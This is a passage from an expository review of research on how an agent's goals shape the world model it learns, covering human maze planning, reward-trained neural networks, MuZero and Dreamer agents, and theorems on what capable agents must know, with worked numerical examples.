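Most of these experiments use what people remembered afterwards to infer the model they planned with. In the published peer review, a reviewer criticised da Silva Castanheira and colleagues for relying on people's own ratings of their awareness. The researchers replied that, in Ho and colleagues' data, the obstacles with high ratings were mostly the same ones that people recalled accurately (a correlation of 0.86) or uncovered with the mouse (0.76).

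This agreement makes the ratings more credible, but it doesn't show that people simplified the maze before they planned. Someone could remember an obstacle because they considered a route and found it blocked. Ho and colleagues tried to rule this out by including search algorithms among the rival predictors, and removing either algorithm made no difference to the fit for recall. But in the just-in-time model, memory also comes from imagined moves, and that model fits the recall data at least as well as Ho and colleagues' model does. The memory tests are therefore better evidence that people plan with only part of the maze in mind than they are for any account of how that part was chosen.

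Chen and colleagues ruled out the simpler explanation that people remember whatever they look at. In an experiment with 100 people, some obstacles were solid and others were only painted on the background, so the ball passed through them. People remembered an obstacle better when it was solid, mainly if the ball would hit it early in its fall. In another experiment with 100 people, the researchers swapped the entrance and exit of a teleporter, which changed the ball's path but hardly changed how the scene looked. People were right about 69% of the objects the ball hit and did no better than chance on the objects it missed. Both experiments changed how the world worked but kept what people stood to gain the same.

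*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) extends value-guided construal to driving to infer attention from people's actions rather than their memory. A good construal leaves out only details that hardly affect the plan, so a person who uses one will usually act just like someone who considers everything. Their actions differ noticeably when the construal doesn't suit the problem.

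*Rational Simplification and Rigidity in Human Planning* reports two preregistered studies, with 377 and 294 adults, in which people could plan with different families of simplified representations. A model in which people avoid both complicated representations and switching between representations explained their good decisions, their mistakes and their reaction times.

In the example maze, a planner might keep its old construal after the goal moves from east to west if switching takes effort. A new construal with only C is worth −7.8, while keeping A and B and adding C is worth −9.8. The planner therefore does better to keep A and B if the effort of replacing the old construal lowers the new one's value by more than 2. Its model would then still contain two obstacles that matter only for reaching the previous goal.

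## Do trained networks learn world models shaped by reward?

Researchers have to infer a person's model of a maze from what that person remembers, looks at or does. With an artificial neural network, they can choose the reward, keep the world the same and read the network's internal state directly. They can also retrain one part of the network while holding the rest fixed.

### The frozen encoder

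Schaffner and colleagues trained neural networks to choose the more diagonal of two striped patches, the same task they gave their human participants. In each network, an encoder turned each image into four noisy numbers, and a downstream part used these numbers to choose a patch. Training minimised the reward lost through mistakes plus a penalty on the information passing through the encoder, much as in the bottleneck theories. Some networks trained under the accuracy rule and others under the reward rule, in which some mistakes lose more reward than others.

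All the encoders were more precise for stripes near horizontal or vertical, which were the most common. But compared with the networks trained for accuracy, those trained for reward were less precise for these common stripes and more precise for diagonals. The theory predicts this shift, and people's choices had shown it too.

Schaffner and colleagues then took networks trained for accuracy, froze their encoders and retrained only the downstream part under the reward rule. These networks lost more reward than networks trained for reward from the start, and making the downstream part larger did not help. The extra loss disappeared when the encoder could change too. All the networks in this comparison were right equally often, so those with frozen encoders lost more reward per mistake.

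The downstream part can't repair the damage because it receives only the encoder's output. If two angles produce the same output, it has to treat them alike, however much computing it does. Information theorists call the general result the data-processing inequality. If a choice y depends on the angle s only through the encoder's output z, then

I(s; y) ≤ I(s; z)

In the same way, software cannot determine whether a blurred number plate shows an 8 or a B if both characters would produce the same blur. The monkey that judged fruit by weight also could not make up for an unsuitable code by thinking harder about each choice.

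Reward can shape a network's encoder even when the information limit is applied at the decision stage. When Schaffner and colleagues moved the information penalty there, the early layers still became more precise where mistakes lost more reward, although the effect was weaker. However, they imposed the limit themselves, on small networks, so their experiment doesn't show that ordinary networks are limited in this way.

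### Models that only need the right values

The striped patches required a single choice at a time, but an agent that plans ahead also needs a world model to predict where its actions would lead. In reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards by trial and error, the usual approach has been to train the model to predict the next state as accurately as possible and then plan with it. In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) object that this separates learning a model from using it. They argue that an agent with limited capacity should devote that capacity to what its planning requires.

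Planning methods often work by repeating one calculation. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, and a function v gives each state a number, such as the total reward the agent can expect from there. The calculation, known as a Bellman update, revises that number by looking one step ahead:

T_π v(s) = E[r(s, a) + γ v(s′)]

Here r is the immediate reward for action a in state s, s′ is the next state, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. A model supplies the rewards and the probability of each next state. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same updates for every policy and function in those sets.

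Suppose a delivery robot can leave a storeroom by a left or a right door. In one building, the left door always leads to the kitchen. In a second building, it leads to a lift that stops at the library half the time and at the garage the other half. The buildings are otherwise identical. Being in the kitchen is worth 5 to the robot, the library 10 and the garage 0. Each trip costs 1, and γ is 0.9. The value of taking the left door is then

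−1 + 0.9 × 5 = 3.5 in the first building

−1 + 0.9 × (½ × 10 + ½ × 0) = 3.5 in the second

A model in which the left door always leads to the kitchen is value equivalent to both buildings. In the second building, the model is wrong about every trip through that door, but the robot plans as well with it as with an accurate model.

If a new job raises the value of the kitchen to 8, the left door is worth 6.2 in the first building but still 3.5 in the second, so the same model no longer works for both. The set of policies also matters, because if the robot only ever uses the right door, its model can contain any error about the left one.

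Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies or functions can only reduce the number of value-equivalent models. With enough of them, only the true model remains, which is relevant to agents with many goals. They also show that training a model to predict the next state can miss a value-equivalent model even when one is available, because it spreads the model's errors without regard to their effect on planning.

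Their experiments limited the models' complexity and compared the two kinds of training on small navigation and control tasks. Value-equivalent models led to better behaviour, especially under the tightest limits. One would expect this if limited capacity is the reason to tailor a model to its use.

### MuZero away from its usual moves

The best-known agent with a model of this kind is MuZero, a DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength in Go, chess and shogi. It turns the current position into an internal state, predicts how each action would change that state, and searches through the predicted futures. It learns to predict rewards, values and its own choice of moves. Training does not require the internal state to resemble the board or the screen.

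*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested whether MuZero's learned model predicts values accurately in the Atari game Breakout and two control tasks, Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. When the agents followed their usual behaviour, the model predicted the total reward over short stretches almost perfectly. Its errors grew over longer stretches, even within the 5 or 10 steps that the agents had been trained to predict.

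The model was less accurate for action sequences the agent was unlikely to take. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models saved early in training were also very inaccurate when used to evaluate the better policies that the same agents later learned. An agent will struggle to find a better policy by planning if its model can't distinguish that policy from worse ones.

MuZero normally guides its search towards moves it already favours. He and colleagues removed this guidance and replaced MuZero's learned value estimates with simulated play, so that the search depended on the model. The search then failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In Cart Pole it partly worked, but much less well than the same search using the true rules. The guidance seems to help partly by keeping the search where the model is accurate.

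These results are consistent with MuZero's model containing little beyond what its goal required, but they could also arise because MuZero learns from its own play and so seldom sees what follows from moves it considers bad. A model trained to predict every pixel would also be less reliable about moves it had hardly seen. He and colleagues suspect that a richer training signal would help the model generalise, but they did not test one. Some of MuZero's dependence on its goal may therefore be indirect, like the thermostat's, whose goal affected later estimates only by changing the room's temperature.

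### Reconstruction, prediction and reward

Agents in the Dreamer family learn a world model and then practise inside it. The model must predict rewards, and in most versions it must also reconstruct the image on the screen. According to *MuDreamer* (2024), reconstruction forces the model's hidden state to carry all the information in an observation. An image has thousands of pixels and the reward is one number, so a moving cloud can affect training more than the small ball that determines the score. As a result, according to *TaskSense* (2026), such models tend to encode irrelevant content and cope less well with visual distractions.

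Reward shapes a Dreamer model only if errors in predicting reward can change the model's representation. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), which introduced the second version, tested removing this influence. Performance improved on 15 games, fell on 22 and stayed about the same on 18. For the third version, *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* reports that learning depends mostly on reconstruction, which is unrelated to the task.

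Latent prediction, like reconstruction, is an alternative to reward. The model predicts its own encoding of the next image instead of the image itself. In *Dreamer-CDP*, Hauri and Zenke (2026) replaced reconstruction with latent prediction. They used Crafter, a simplified version of Minecraft in which rewards are rare. The score gives extra weight to achievements that agents seldom reach.

| What shapes the world model | Crafter score |
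|---|---|
| Reconstruction and reward (DreamerV3) | 14.5% |
| Latent prediction and reward (Dreamer-CDP) | 16.2% |
| Latent prediction, without the influence of reward | 12.7% |
| Value and action prediction, and reward (MuDreamer) | 7.3% |
| Reward, without reconstruction or latent prediction | 3.2% |

All five models also learn to predict when an episode will end, and have some internal consistency terms. The difference between the first two rows could be due to chance. Adding reward to latent prediction helps somewhat, but reward this rare is a weak training signal by itself. A reward-trained model may therefore lack a feature because the agent had too little experience to learn that it mattered, rather than because the model left it out to save capacity.

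These scores measure how well the agents play, not what their models contain. To examine the contents, Pendharkar (2026), in *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*, trained the same encoder with several different signals on tiny images, each with a corner patch in one of two states. In some versions the agent's actions changed the patch, and in others it changed randomly by itself. The reward depended on the patch in only some versions. Pendharkar then tested how often a simple classifier could identify the patch's state from the encoder's output, where guessing gives 50%.

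| Training signal | Agent controls patch, reward depends on it | Agent controls patch, no effect on reward | Random patch, no effect on reward | Random patch, reward depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Latent prediction | 51% | 51% | 52% | 52% |
| Latent prediction, given the action | 51% | 51% | 52% | 52% |
| Latent prediction and reward | 100% | 51% | 52% | 100% |

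Reconstruction kept the patch in every case, while latent prediction with reward added kept it only when the patch affected the reward. The patch in the last column is like the randomly filled bird feeder, which a representation trained only for prediction can lose. Few reward labels were needed to prevent this loss. The classifier was right 77% of the time when 2% of the training steps had a reward label, and always right when 5% did.

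Pendharkar argues that latent prediction drops whatever it can't predict. Consistent with this, latent prediction kept a patch that never changed in a similar environment. But the third row of the table doesn't fit this explanation well. When the agent controls the patch, knowing the action should make the patch's next state predictable, yet the encoder still lost the patch. Some of the loss may therefore come from how these small networks learned. The experiments used only three training runs per condition, though the main differences are too large for this to matter much.

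Training for reward carries the opposite danger, since a representation learned from one task's reward may lack features that another task needs, as *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) notes. In Pendharkar's environment, an agent trained when the patch was irrelevant would, like the networks with frozen encoders, have to relearn its encoder if the reward later depended on the patch.

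### The same reward, different distinctions

Reward alone doesn't determine a network's representation. In *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026) trained two networks to find the goal in a branching maze. The networks had the same architecture except for their output layers, and both solved the task. One was trained with DQN, which learns how much each action is worth, and the other with PPO, which mainly learns which action to take.

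The DQN network represented two places similarly if they played the same part in the maze, such as mirror-image junctions at the same distance from the goal. The PPO network represented places similarly if they required the same move. To check whether this difference came from how the two methods collect experience, Halvagal and colleagues tested a third method that learns values, like DQN, but gathers its data as PPO does, and found that its representations resembled DQN's.

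PPO's grouping is closer to what rational inattention predicts for a single choice, where an agent forms only one belief for each action it takes. But Halvagal and colleagues measured how similar the representations were, not whether the networks could no longer distinguish the places. Two junctions can have very similar representations that still differ enough for a later layer to distinguish them.

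The difference may matter when the goal changes. After training on one Atari game, DQN networks generally learned a new one faster, while PPO networks gained little or did worse. DQN did badly when moving from Space Invaders to Pong, perhaps because Space Invaders has left-right symmetry and Pong has top-bottom symmetry. Halvagal and colleagues call the link between representations and transfer a correlation because they did not change the representations directly.

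Rewards can also alter a representation without any further training. *From Memories to Maps* (2025) studies transformers with fixed weights that learn a new maze from a record of recent moves and rewards. In some mazes, setting every reward in the record to zero changed the layout of the network's internal map. With the rewards included, the rewarded place was sometimes further from the others on that map. This test comes close to changing the payoffs while keeping the world the same.

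### Are large networks limited enough?

Rational inattention assumes a penalty for keeping information. A large network may have room for far more than its task requires, so limited capacity may not explain what it leaves out. Pendharkar tested this by widening the encoder's output from 16 numbers to 1,024. With latent prediction alone, the classifier's accuracy on the random, reward-relevant patch rose only from 51% to 56%. The network had room for the extra bit, but its training did not favor keeping it.

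The same applies to the patch that had no effect on reward. Rational inattention also predicts that an agent will never track a feature that doesn't affect its payoff, however much capacity the agent has. Finding that a reward-trained network lacks such a feature therefore supports the theory's conclusion but not its explanation.

Training can produce different precision for different stakes even without a capacity limit. Suppose a network learns to estimate two quantities by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the network in the direction that reduces its loss fastest. Each estimate has its own parameter, both start with the same error, and the loss gives their squared errors weights of 4 and 1. By the time the error in the second estimate has halved, the error in the first has fallen to a sixteenth of its starting value. With more training, both errors would shrink towards zero,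 whereas an agent limited to one bit would never track the second quantity. An observer who measured the errors only early in training might mistakenly conclude that the network had little capacity and was using it for the first quantity.

The frozen-encoder result also depends on internal noise limiting what later layers can recover. Suppose an encoder shrinks an unimportant quantity to a thousandth of its size. Without noise, a later layer can recover it exactly by multiplying by 1,000. But if the quantity follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the encoder adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to its output, that output carries less than a hundredth of a bit about the quantity. It would carry 6.6 bits if the encoder had passed the quantity on at full size. Freezing the encoder of a large network with little noise might therefore do less harm than it did in Schaffner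 and colleagues' networks, if the later layers had enough training to recover what the encoder had shrunk.

Some evidence suggests that limited capacity still matters in practice. Distracting backgrounds make Dreamer agents perform worse, even though a model with ample capacity and training could encode the background without losing anything it needed. But distractions could also hurt performance by slowing learning, so this doesn't show that the network lacks capacity. How much capacity a network needs also depends on its environment. A thousand numbers are plenty for a 12-by-12-pixel image with one important patch, but even a very large network can't represent every detail of a city street.

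A model trained for one task may still keep much general information. *See What I Need, Dream What I Want* (2026) describes a navigation system that predicts future views in a representation space it learns for itself. Decoders recovered free space, depth and the layout of objects more accurately from one predicted state than from the summary features that four pretrained image encoders extracted from the actual future view. The system collided in 13.45% of episodes when it predicted in its own space, and in 22% when it predicted the features of a pretrained encoder. Almost any route requires knowing where the obstacles are, so the recovered information relates more to navigation in general than to a particular destination.

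Large language models complicate the question because they learn most of what they represent before anyone gives them a particular task. Halvagal and colleagues described their maze to Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. Places that required the same move had similar representations however the researchers described the maze. Places with the same role in the maze stood out only when the prompt drew the maze as a tree, and not when it listed the connections. So what the model represented depended on the wording as well as the task. The researchers say it is unknown whether and how later training with rewards changes such representations.

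One way to isolate the effect of reward is to train the world model without it at first. In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026), agents explore using a signal that does not depend on the task, and the task's reward can train the part that chooses actions but not the model. Data and rewards from the task update the model only in a later stage. Comparing the model before and after that stage could show what the reward changed. This comparison is not possible if prediction and reward shape the model together from the start, as in the standard Dreamer agents. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) warns that in such cases the reward may already have selected what the representation contains.

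## Does having many goals restore the separation?

Most of the agents discussed so far have one goal at a time. People and animals use the same eyes to find food, avoid danger and recognise friends. An agent with many goals may do best with a model of the world that isn't tailored to any one of them. If so, general-purpose agents could regain something like the separation principle, which specialised agents lose.

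### Seeing salt or seeing suitability

*The interface theory of perception* (Hoffman, Singh and Prakash, 2015) makes the best-known case against accurate perception. It compares what we see to desktop icons, which help people use files without showing how the computer stores them. It argues that evolution favours useful perception, and that useful perception is rarely accurate.

*Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this view with a frog whose eggs hatch only in moderately salty water. The frog needs to know only whether a pool's salt level is suitable. If it has only a few percepts, it does best to see pools that are too fresh and pools that are too salty as the same.

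Mark, Marion and Hoffman (2010) tested the idea with evolutionary games, in which simulated animals with different perceptual systems compete for resources. In these and later simulations, perception tuned to payoffs drove accurate perception to extinction. *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2021) adds a theorem under which animals that maximise expected payoff have an advantage over animals that try to estimate the true state of the world.

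The simulations used one payoff function at a time. Hoffman and Singh (2012) considered animals with several payoff functions but saw no reason this should make perception more accurate. They left the question open until someone modelled it.

Berke and colleagues did so ten years later. Suppose a pool can have any of 11 levels of salt, and the frog sees each pool in one of two colours. In one of their examples, the payoffs from the freshest level to the saltiest are 0, 2, 10, 15, 19, 20, 19, 15, 10, 2 and 0. Let these be the frog's payoffs for laying eggs. The frog also eats larvae, which are worth 20 at the freshest level, 18 at the next, and so on down to 0 at the saltiest. If the frog can always find a pool of the colour it wants, its average payoffs are:

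| Levels that share a colour | Laying eggs | Eating larvae | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The middle five, and all the others | 17.6 | 10 | 27.6 |
| The freshest three, and all the others | 12.5 | 18 | 30.5 |

The first frog sees suitability for eggs. When it is hungry, what it sees doesn't help it choose a pool, because pools of both colours contain the same number of larvae on average. The second frog sees salt, though coarsely, and does better overall.

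In the simulations by Berke and colleagues, 1,000 animals each made 100 choices per generation, and those with higher payoffs had more offspring. The animals always knew which payoff function applied, but had to use the same two colours for every function. Berke and colleagues count a perceptual system as accurate, or veridical, if it preserves order, meaning that everything in one colour is higher on the scale than everything in the other.

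Accurate perception dominated after 1,500 generations in only 8% of simulations with one payoff function, 12% with five, more than half with 200, and 97% with 2,000. The variety of the payoff functions mattered more than their number. With just two functions, accurate perception dominated every time when they overlapped by only about 10%, and 91% of the time when they overlapped by about 50%.

With 2,000 payoff functions, 82% of the final animals divided the scale as evenly as possible, into groups of five and six levels. An engineer who knew nothing about the animals' needs might choose the same division.

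### Which distinctions survive

Preserving the order of 11 levels with two colours is a modest kind of accuracy. Dalla Riva, in *Between Interface and Truth*, works out more generally what a perceptual system should preserve if it has to serve a mix of tasks. The proof uses a measure of how strongly the mix separates two states of the world, w₁ and w₂:

σ²(w₁, w₂) = E[(f(w₁) − f(w₂))²]

Here f(w) is the value of state w for a particular task, and E is the average over tasks, weighted by their frequency and importance. If σ² is zero, the two states are equally good for almost every task, and an animal loses nothing by confusing them. If σ² is positive, confusing them causes some loss, so an animal with enough percepts should distinguish them.

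The traveller in the earlier example didn't need to distinguish roadworks from an engine fault, and the mechanic didn't need to distinguish roadworks from a clear road. Someone with both goals has to distinguish between a clear road, roadworks and an engine fault. But neither goal gives them a reason to notice whether the roadworks are for a gas pipe or a water pipe.

Dalla Riva calls this result ecological veridicality. Adding tasks never reduces the number of distinctions an animal needs, but perception becomes fully accurate only if, for every pair of states, at least one task requires telling them apart. If the animal has too few percepts for all the distinctions, it should give up those that matter least across its mix of tasks. Hoffman and colleagues' result is the special case of a single task.

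Both arguments assume that perception stays fixed while goals change. Berke and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing out that people still see visual illusions after learning that they are illusions, though they acknowledge the assumption is controversial. The experiments with striped patches suggest that payoffs can change perception through training. But if perception changes only over many trials, it can't adapt each time a person switches from looking for food to looking for a friend.

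An animal could also escape the pressure towards accuracy by having many senses. Berke and colleagues note that if an animal can perceive more dimensions than it has tasks, each dimension can specialise in one or a few tasks.

### Bets that reveal a world model

A different line of work examines what an agent must know if it succeeds at many goals, whatever process produced the agent. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an environment with a finite number of states, each reachable from every other. The agent can see the current state, and each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. A goal is a sequence of things to achieve, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence.

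Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is good enough at goals of this kind, anyone who can see which actions it chooses for which goals can calculate the environment's transition probabilities. The proof uses either-or goals that work like bets.

Suppose the delivery robot's left door leads to a lift that sometimes stops at the library and otherwise at the garage. An observer who wants to know how often the lift stops at the library gives the robot a goal. The robot must press a red or a green button and then take the lift ten times, returning to the storeroom after each trip. It succeeds if it presses green and the lift stops at the library at most r times, or if it presses red and the lift stops there more than r times.

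If the true probability is 0.7, a perfect robot presses red when r is 6, because red then has a 65% chance of success. It presses green when r is 7, because green then has a 62% chance. By varying r and seeing where the robot switches, the observer can infer that the probability is between about 0.64 and 0.74. With 100 trips instead of ten, the range is about one percentage point wide.

The observer never sees the lift move and learns only from which button the robot presses, so the robot's policy must already contain the information. A robot with a single job could have planned with a value-equivalent model in which the left door always led to the kitchen, but that model would not help it place these bets.

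Real agents make mistakes, especially near the switching point, where both buttons have similar chances and pressing the wrong one costs little. Suppose that for every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If P is the true probability of a transition and P̂ is the reconstructed one, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

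For a probability of 0.7 and an agent that achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate, the error is at most 6.8 percentage points at depth 101 and 3.4 points at depth 401, so making the goals about four times as long halves the bound. Even an agent that usually fails must have an accurate model if its success rate on very long goals is still at least a fixed fraction of the best possible rate.

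The formula's bound is looser for rare events, relative to their probability. If a transition has a probability of 0.001, the bound at depth 101 is 0.0047, almost five times that probability. The agent could badly misjudge how often the event happens, or not know that it happens at all.

The argument requires long goals. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be perfect at goals it must achieve with its next action even though its choices put no limit on any transition probability. To choose between two doors, the agent only needs to know which is more likely to lead to the library, and that door might lead there 90% of the time or 2% of the time.

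In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues trained agents that failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The reconstructed models were still accurate on average, and their error fell with goal depth at about the rate the theorem gives for competent agents. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the proof to agents that choose at random between actions, if δ is less than one half. Such agents still need to know their environment, but an observer can't reconstruct it as precisely from their choices.

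These theorems are about the information in an agent's choices. They don't show whether the agent uses a world model to plan, or what form the information takes inside the agent.

### Good on average

Richens and colleagues' theorem requires the agent to be competent at every one of the goals in the proof. Nayebi's *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) requires only that the agent have low regret on average, where regret is the fraction of the best possible success rate that the agent loses. If one side of a bet has a 90% chance of winning and the agent picks the other side a tenth of the time, it wins 82% of the time instead of 90%, so its regret is about 9%. On a bet with odds of 51 to 49, the same error rate would lead to a regret of only 0.4%. An agent with low average regret must therefore get most of the lopsided bets right.

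Nayebi proves that the average error in the reconstructed transition probabilities is then at most the sum of two main terms. One is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of trials in each bet, as before. The other is proportional to the agent's average regret, and longer bets do not remove it.

Nayebi also considers agents that can't see the whole state. Suppose two floors of a building have identical corridors, but the left door leads to the library on one floor and to the garage on the other. A robot that doesn't remember how it got there will place the same bet about the left door on both floors, and be wrong on one. Nayebi proves more generally that if two histories end with the same view but call for opposite, confident bets, an agent with low regret must have a memory that distinguishes them.

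When an agent's vision is limited, simple bets reveal less. An agent will bet on an outcome whether it thinks the probability is 60% or 90%, so its choice shows only whether it considers the outcome more likely than not. To find the probability it assigns, an observer can offer it a choice between betting on the outcome and entering a lottery with known odds, and then vary the odds.

In all these results, an agent need not draw distinctions that its goals never test. Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026), in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, prove a version of these results for agents with a limited set of actions, such as a robot arm that can pick up any block with nothing on top of it. Such an agent must contain a partial world model that covers the effects of those actions, but the arm may know nothing else about the table.

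Nayebi proves that two agents' memories must group histories in exactly the same way, although they may label the groups differently, if the agents meet two conditions. Both must approach the best possible performance on the same set of bets, and neither can remember any distinction that makes no difference to a confident bet. The second condition is demanding, since a large network can easily remember more than it needs. That extra information may help explain why the two networks that solved the same branching maze could still represent it differently.

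### What one goal reveals

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculate how much an agent with only one goal must know. They consider an environment with n states and m actions, about which an observer initially knows nothing. The observer then learns which action the best policy takes in each state. If the reward depends only on the state and is not the same everywhere, this gives the observer exactly

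n log₂ m bits

of information about the environment, on average over all possible environments.

The proof relies on symmetry. There are mⁿ policies, or ways to assign an action to each state. If one policy is best in some environment, then swapping the effects of the actions produces another environment in which a different policy is best. Each policy is therefore best in an equal share of the possible environments, so learning which policy is best narrows down the environments by a factor of mⁿ.

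Richens and colleagues' experiment had 20 states and five actions, so a policy for a single goal contains about 46 bits. A complete model of that environment consists of 1,900 independent probabilities, so even the policies for 40 different goals would together contain less than one bit per probability.

The optimal policy conveys the same number of bits whatever the reward, but the reward determines which facts those bits convey. For example, a robot's best policy reveals which door is better for reaching the kitchen if the kitchen is its goal, and which is better for reaching the garage if the garage is its goal. Harwood and colleagues' result therefore doesn't restore the separation for an agent with one goal. The result applies to policies that are exactly optimal, use no randomness or memory, and can see the whole state. It also counts only the information the policy reveals, and the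 agent may know more.

### Averaging the stakes

The theorems set a minimum on what a competent agent must know, but don't determine how it should divide a limited capacity. To examine that, we return to the greenhouse, with a limit of two bits. The first crop has stakes weights of 4 for temperature and 1 for humidity, and these weights are reversed for the second.

Suppose one grower raises both crops in turn and has to choose a single sensor for the whole year. Let pₖ be the share of the time spent on crop k, and wₖᵢ the weight of quantity i for that crop. The average loss is

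Σₖ pₖ Σᵢ wₖᵢ Dᵢ = Σᵢ w̄ᵢ Dᵢ, where w̄ᵢ = Σₖ pₖ wₖᵢ

The errors Dᵢ do not depend on the crop, because the sensor stays the same. The grower should therefore choose the sensor as if there were one crop with the average weights.

| Time spent on the first crop | Average weights | Bits for temperature and humidity | Squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 and 1 | 1.5 and 0.5 | 0.125 and 0.5 |
| 90% | 3.7 and 1.3 | 1.38 and 0.62 | 0.15 and 0.42 |
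| 75% | 3.25 and 1.75 | 1.22 and 0.78 | 0.18 and 0.34 |
| 50% | 2.5 and 2.5 | 1 and 1 | 0.25 and 0.25 |

In the last row, the sensor treats both quantities alike, as it would if the grower wanted to minimise the total squared error. This sensor would not be ideal for either crop alone. For the first crop, this general-purpose sensor gives a loss of 1.25, which is a little worse than the 1 from that crop's ideal sensor and much better than the 2.125 from the second crop's.

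Adding more goals has the same effect if they are varied enough. Suppose the grower raises 100 crops for equal lengths of time, and each crop is equally likely to be the first or second type. The split will typically be within about five percentage points of 50–50. With a 55–45 split, the best sensor uses 1.04 bits for one quantity and 0.96 for the other.

But if three quarters of all crops are of the first type, the sensor will allocate more bits to temperature, 1.22 to 0.78, however many crops there are. Adding goals averages out the differences between them, but not a bias that most of them share. The remaining bias reflects the whole mix, and no single crop in the table has weights that would produce it.

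The averaging also depends on the sensor staying the same. If the grower can adjust it whenever the crop changes, the best plan is to use the ideal sensor for each crop, which lowers the average loss from 1.25 to 1. Having many goals then does nothing to even out what the grower perceives on any given day. The argument for accuracy is therefore strongest for parts of an agent that change slowly, such as the structure of an eye, and weakest for attention, which can shift to whatever the current goal requires.

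## How much of a goal can be read back from what an agent tracks?

In the greenhouse examples so far, we knew the stakes weights and used them to work out what the grower should track. Now suppose an observer can measure how accurately a grower estimates temperature and humidity, but doesn't know what the grower wants. Inferring a goal from what an agent tracks is the inverse problem. To solve it, the observer looks for goal traces, which are features of what the agent tracks, or how precisely, that would have been different if the agent had a different goal.

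### From errors to stakes

An agent that divides its capacity in the best way makes wᵢDᵢ equal for every quantity it tracks. If the grower tracks both temperature and humidity, it follows that

w₁/w₂ = D₂/D₁

A grower with two bits and weights of 4 and 1 has squared errors of 0.125 and 0.5, so the observer would correctly infer that temperature matters four times as much as the other quantity. The observer doesn't need to know the grower's capacity or how variable the two quantities are. But each D is an average squared error, so measuring it takes many observations. With 400 independent observations of each error, the inferred ratio would typically be off by about 10%.

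If the grower doesn't track humidity, the observer learns less. With half a bit, the same grower uses all of it on temperature, and the errors are 0.5 for temperature and 1 for humidity. A grower ignores humidity whenever w₂σ₂² is at most w₁D₁, so the observer can conclude only that w₁/w₂ is at least 1/0.5, or 2. The true ratio is 4, but a ratio of 2 or 1,000 would have produced the same errors.

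| Capacity | Squared errors | What the observer can infer about w₁/w₂ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 and 1 | Nothing |
| Half a bit | 0.5 and 1 | At least 2 |
| 1 bit | 0.25 and 1 | At least 4 |
| 2 bits | 0.125 and 0.5 | Exactly 4 |

With much more capacity, the trace becomes hard to detect again because both errors, though still in the same ratio, become too small to measure. The goals of an agent with free and unlimited information leave no trace of this kind.

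### Opposite goals, same sensor

Even perfect measurements of the errors would not reveal what temperature the grower wants. Suppose the temperature is x, the grower changes it by a, and the loss is w(x + a − r)², where r is the setpoint. The best action is a = r − x̂. Putting this into the loss gives

w(x + r − x̂ − r)² = w(x − x̂)²

An error of one degree does the same harm whether the grower wants the greenhouse at 15 degrees or at 25, so the setpoint cancels out.

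In the LQG problem, the best sensor also doesn't depend on the setpoint. Tanaka and colleagues consider a controller that tries to hold every variable at zero, but the variables can be measured relative to any other setpoint. This adds at most a known constant to the dynamics, which shifts the actions but leaves K and the stakes matrix Θ unchanged. The loss from estimation error is still tr(ΘΣ), so the same sensor is best. For example, two people who want different room temperatures but mind deviations equally would need the same thermometer.

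Choices among a few options have a similar symmetry. In the example of the coin under the cup, one person could win 1 for naming the side that faces up, and another for naming the side that faces down. If each bit costs 0.3, both will be right 91% of the time and will form the same beliefs about the coin, differing only in which side they name. This holds for any cost of information that doesn't depend on the goal, because a signal's value depends on the best payoff available after receiving it, not on which action earns that payoff.

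An agent's hopes about things it can't change don't affect what it learns. *Identification of Rational Inattention—Additive Random Utility Models* (Kristensen and Zhu, 2026) proves that a rationally inattentive agent behaves the same way if every option's payoff changes by the same amount, even if that amount depends on the state of the world. Suppose a farmer deciding whether to irrigate dreads rain because of an outdoor wedding. If rain would spoil the wedding equally whether or not the farmer irrigates, the wedding gives the farmer no extra reason to check the forecast.

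Together, these two results imply that with only two options, people with exactly opposite preferences learn the same things. If the options pay a and b in some state, someone with the opposite preferences values them at −a and −b. Swapping the two original payoffs and then subtracting a + b from both gives the same values.

With three options, this no longer has to be true. Suppose that instead of guessing how the coin landed, a person can decline to guess and receive 2. Someone who wants money will decline without looking. Someone who wants to leave with as little money as possible has to guess wrong, so they have a reason to look under the cup.

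When payoffs are not quadratic, an agent's precision can also reveal where on a scale its goal lies. Of the two savers that Sims compared, the more risk-averse one learned more precisely about low levels of wealth, so an observer could infer what that saver fears. If an animal's reward peaks at a certain amount of salt, as in Schaffner and colleagues' example, an observer could find that amount from the dip in precision around it. But if the animal chooses between two foods at a time, the dip doesn't show whether it seeks that amount of salt or avoids it, because the loss from confusing two foods is the difference between their rewards, whichever one the animal prefers.

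### Means and ends

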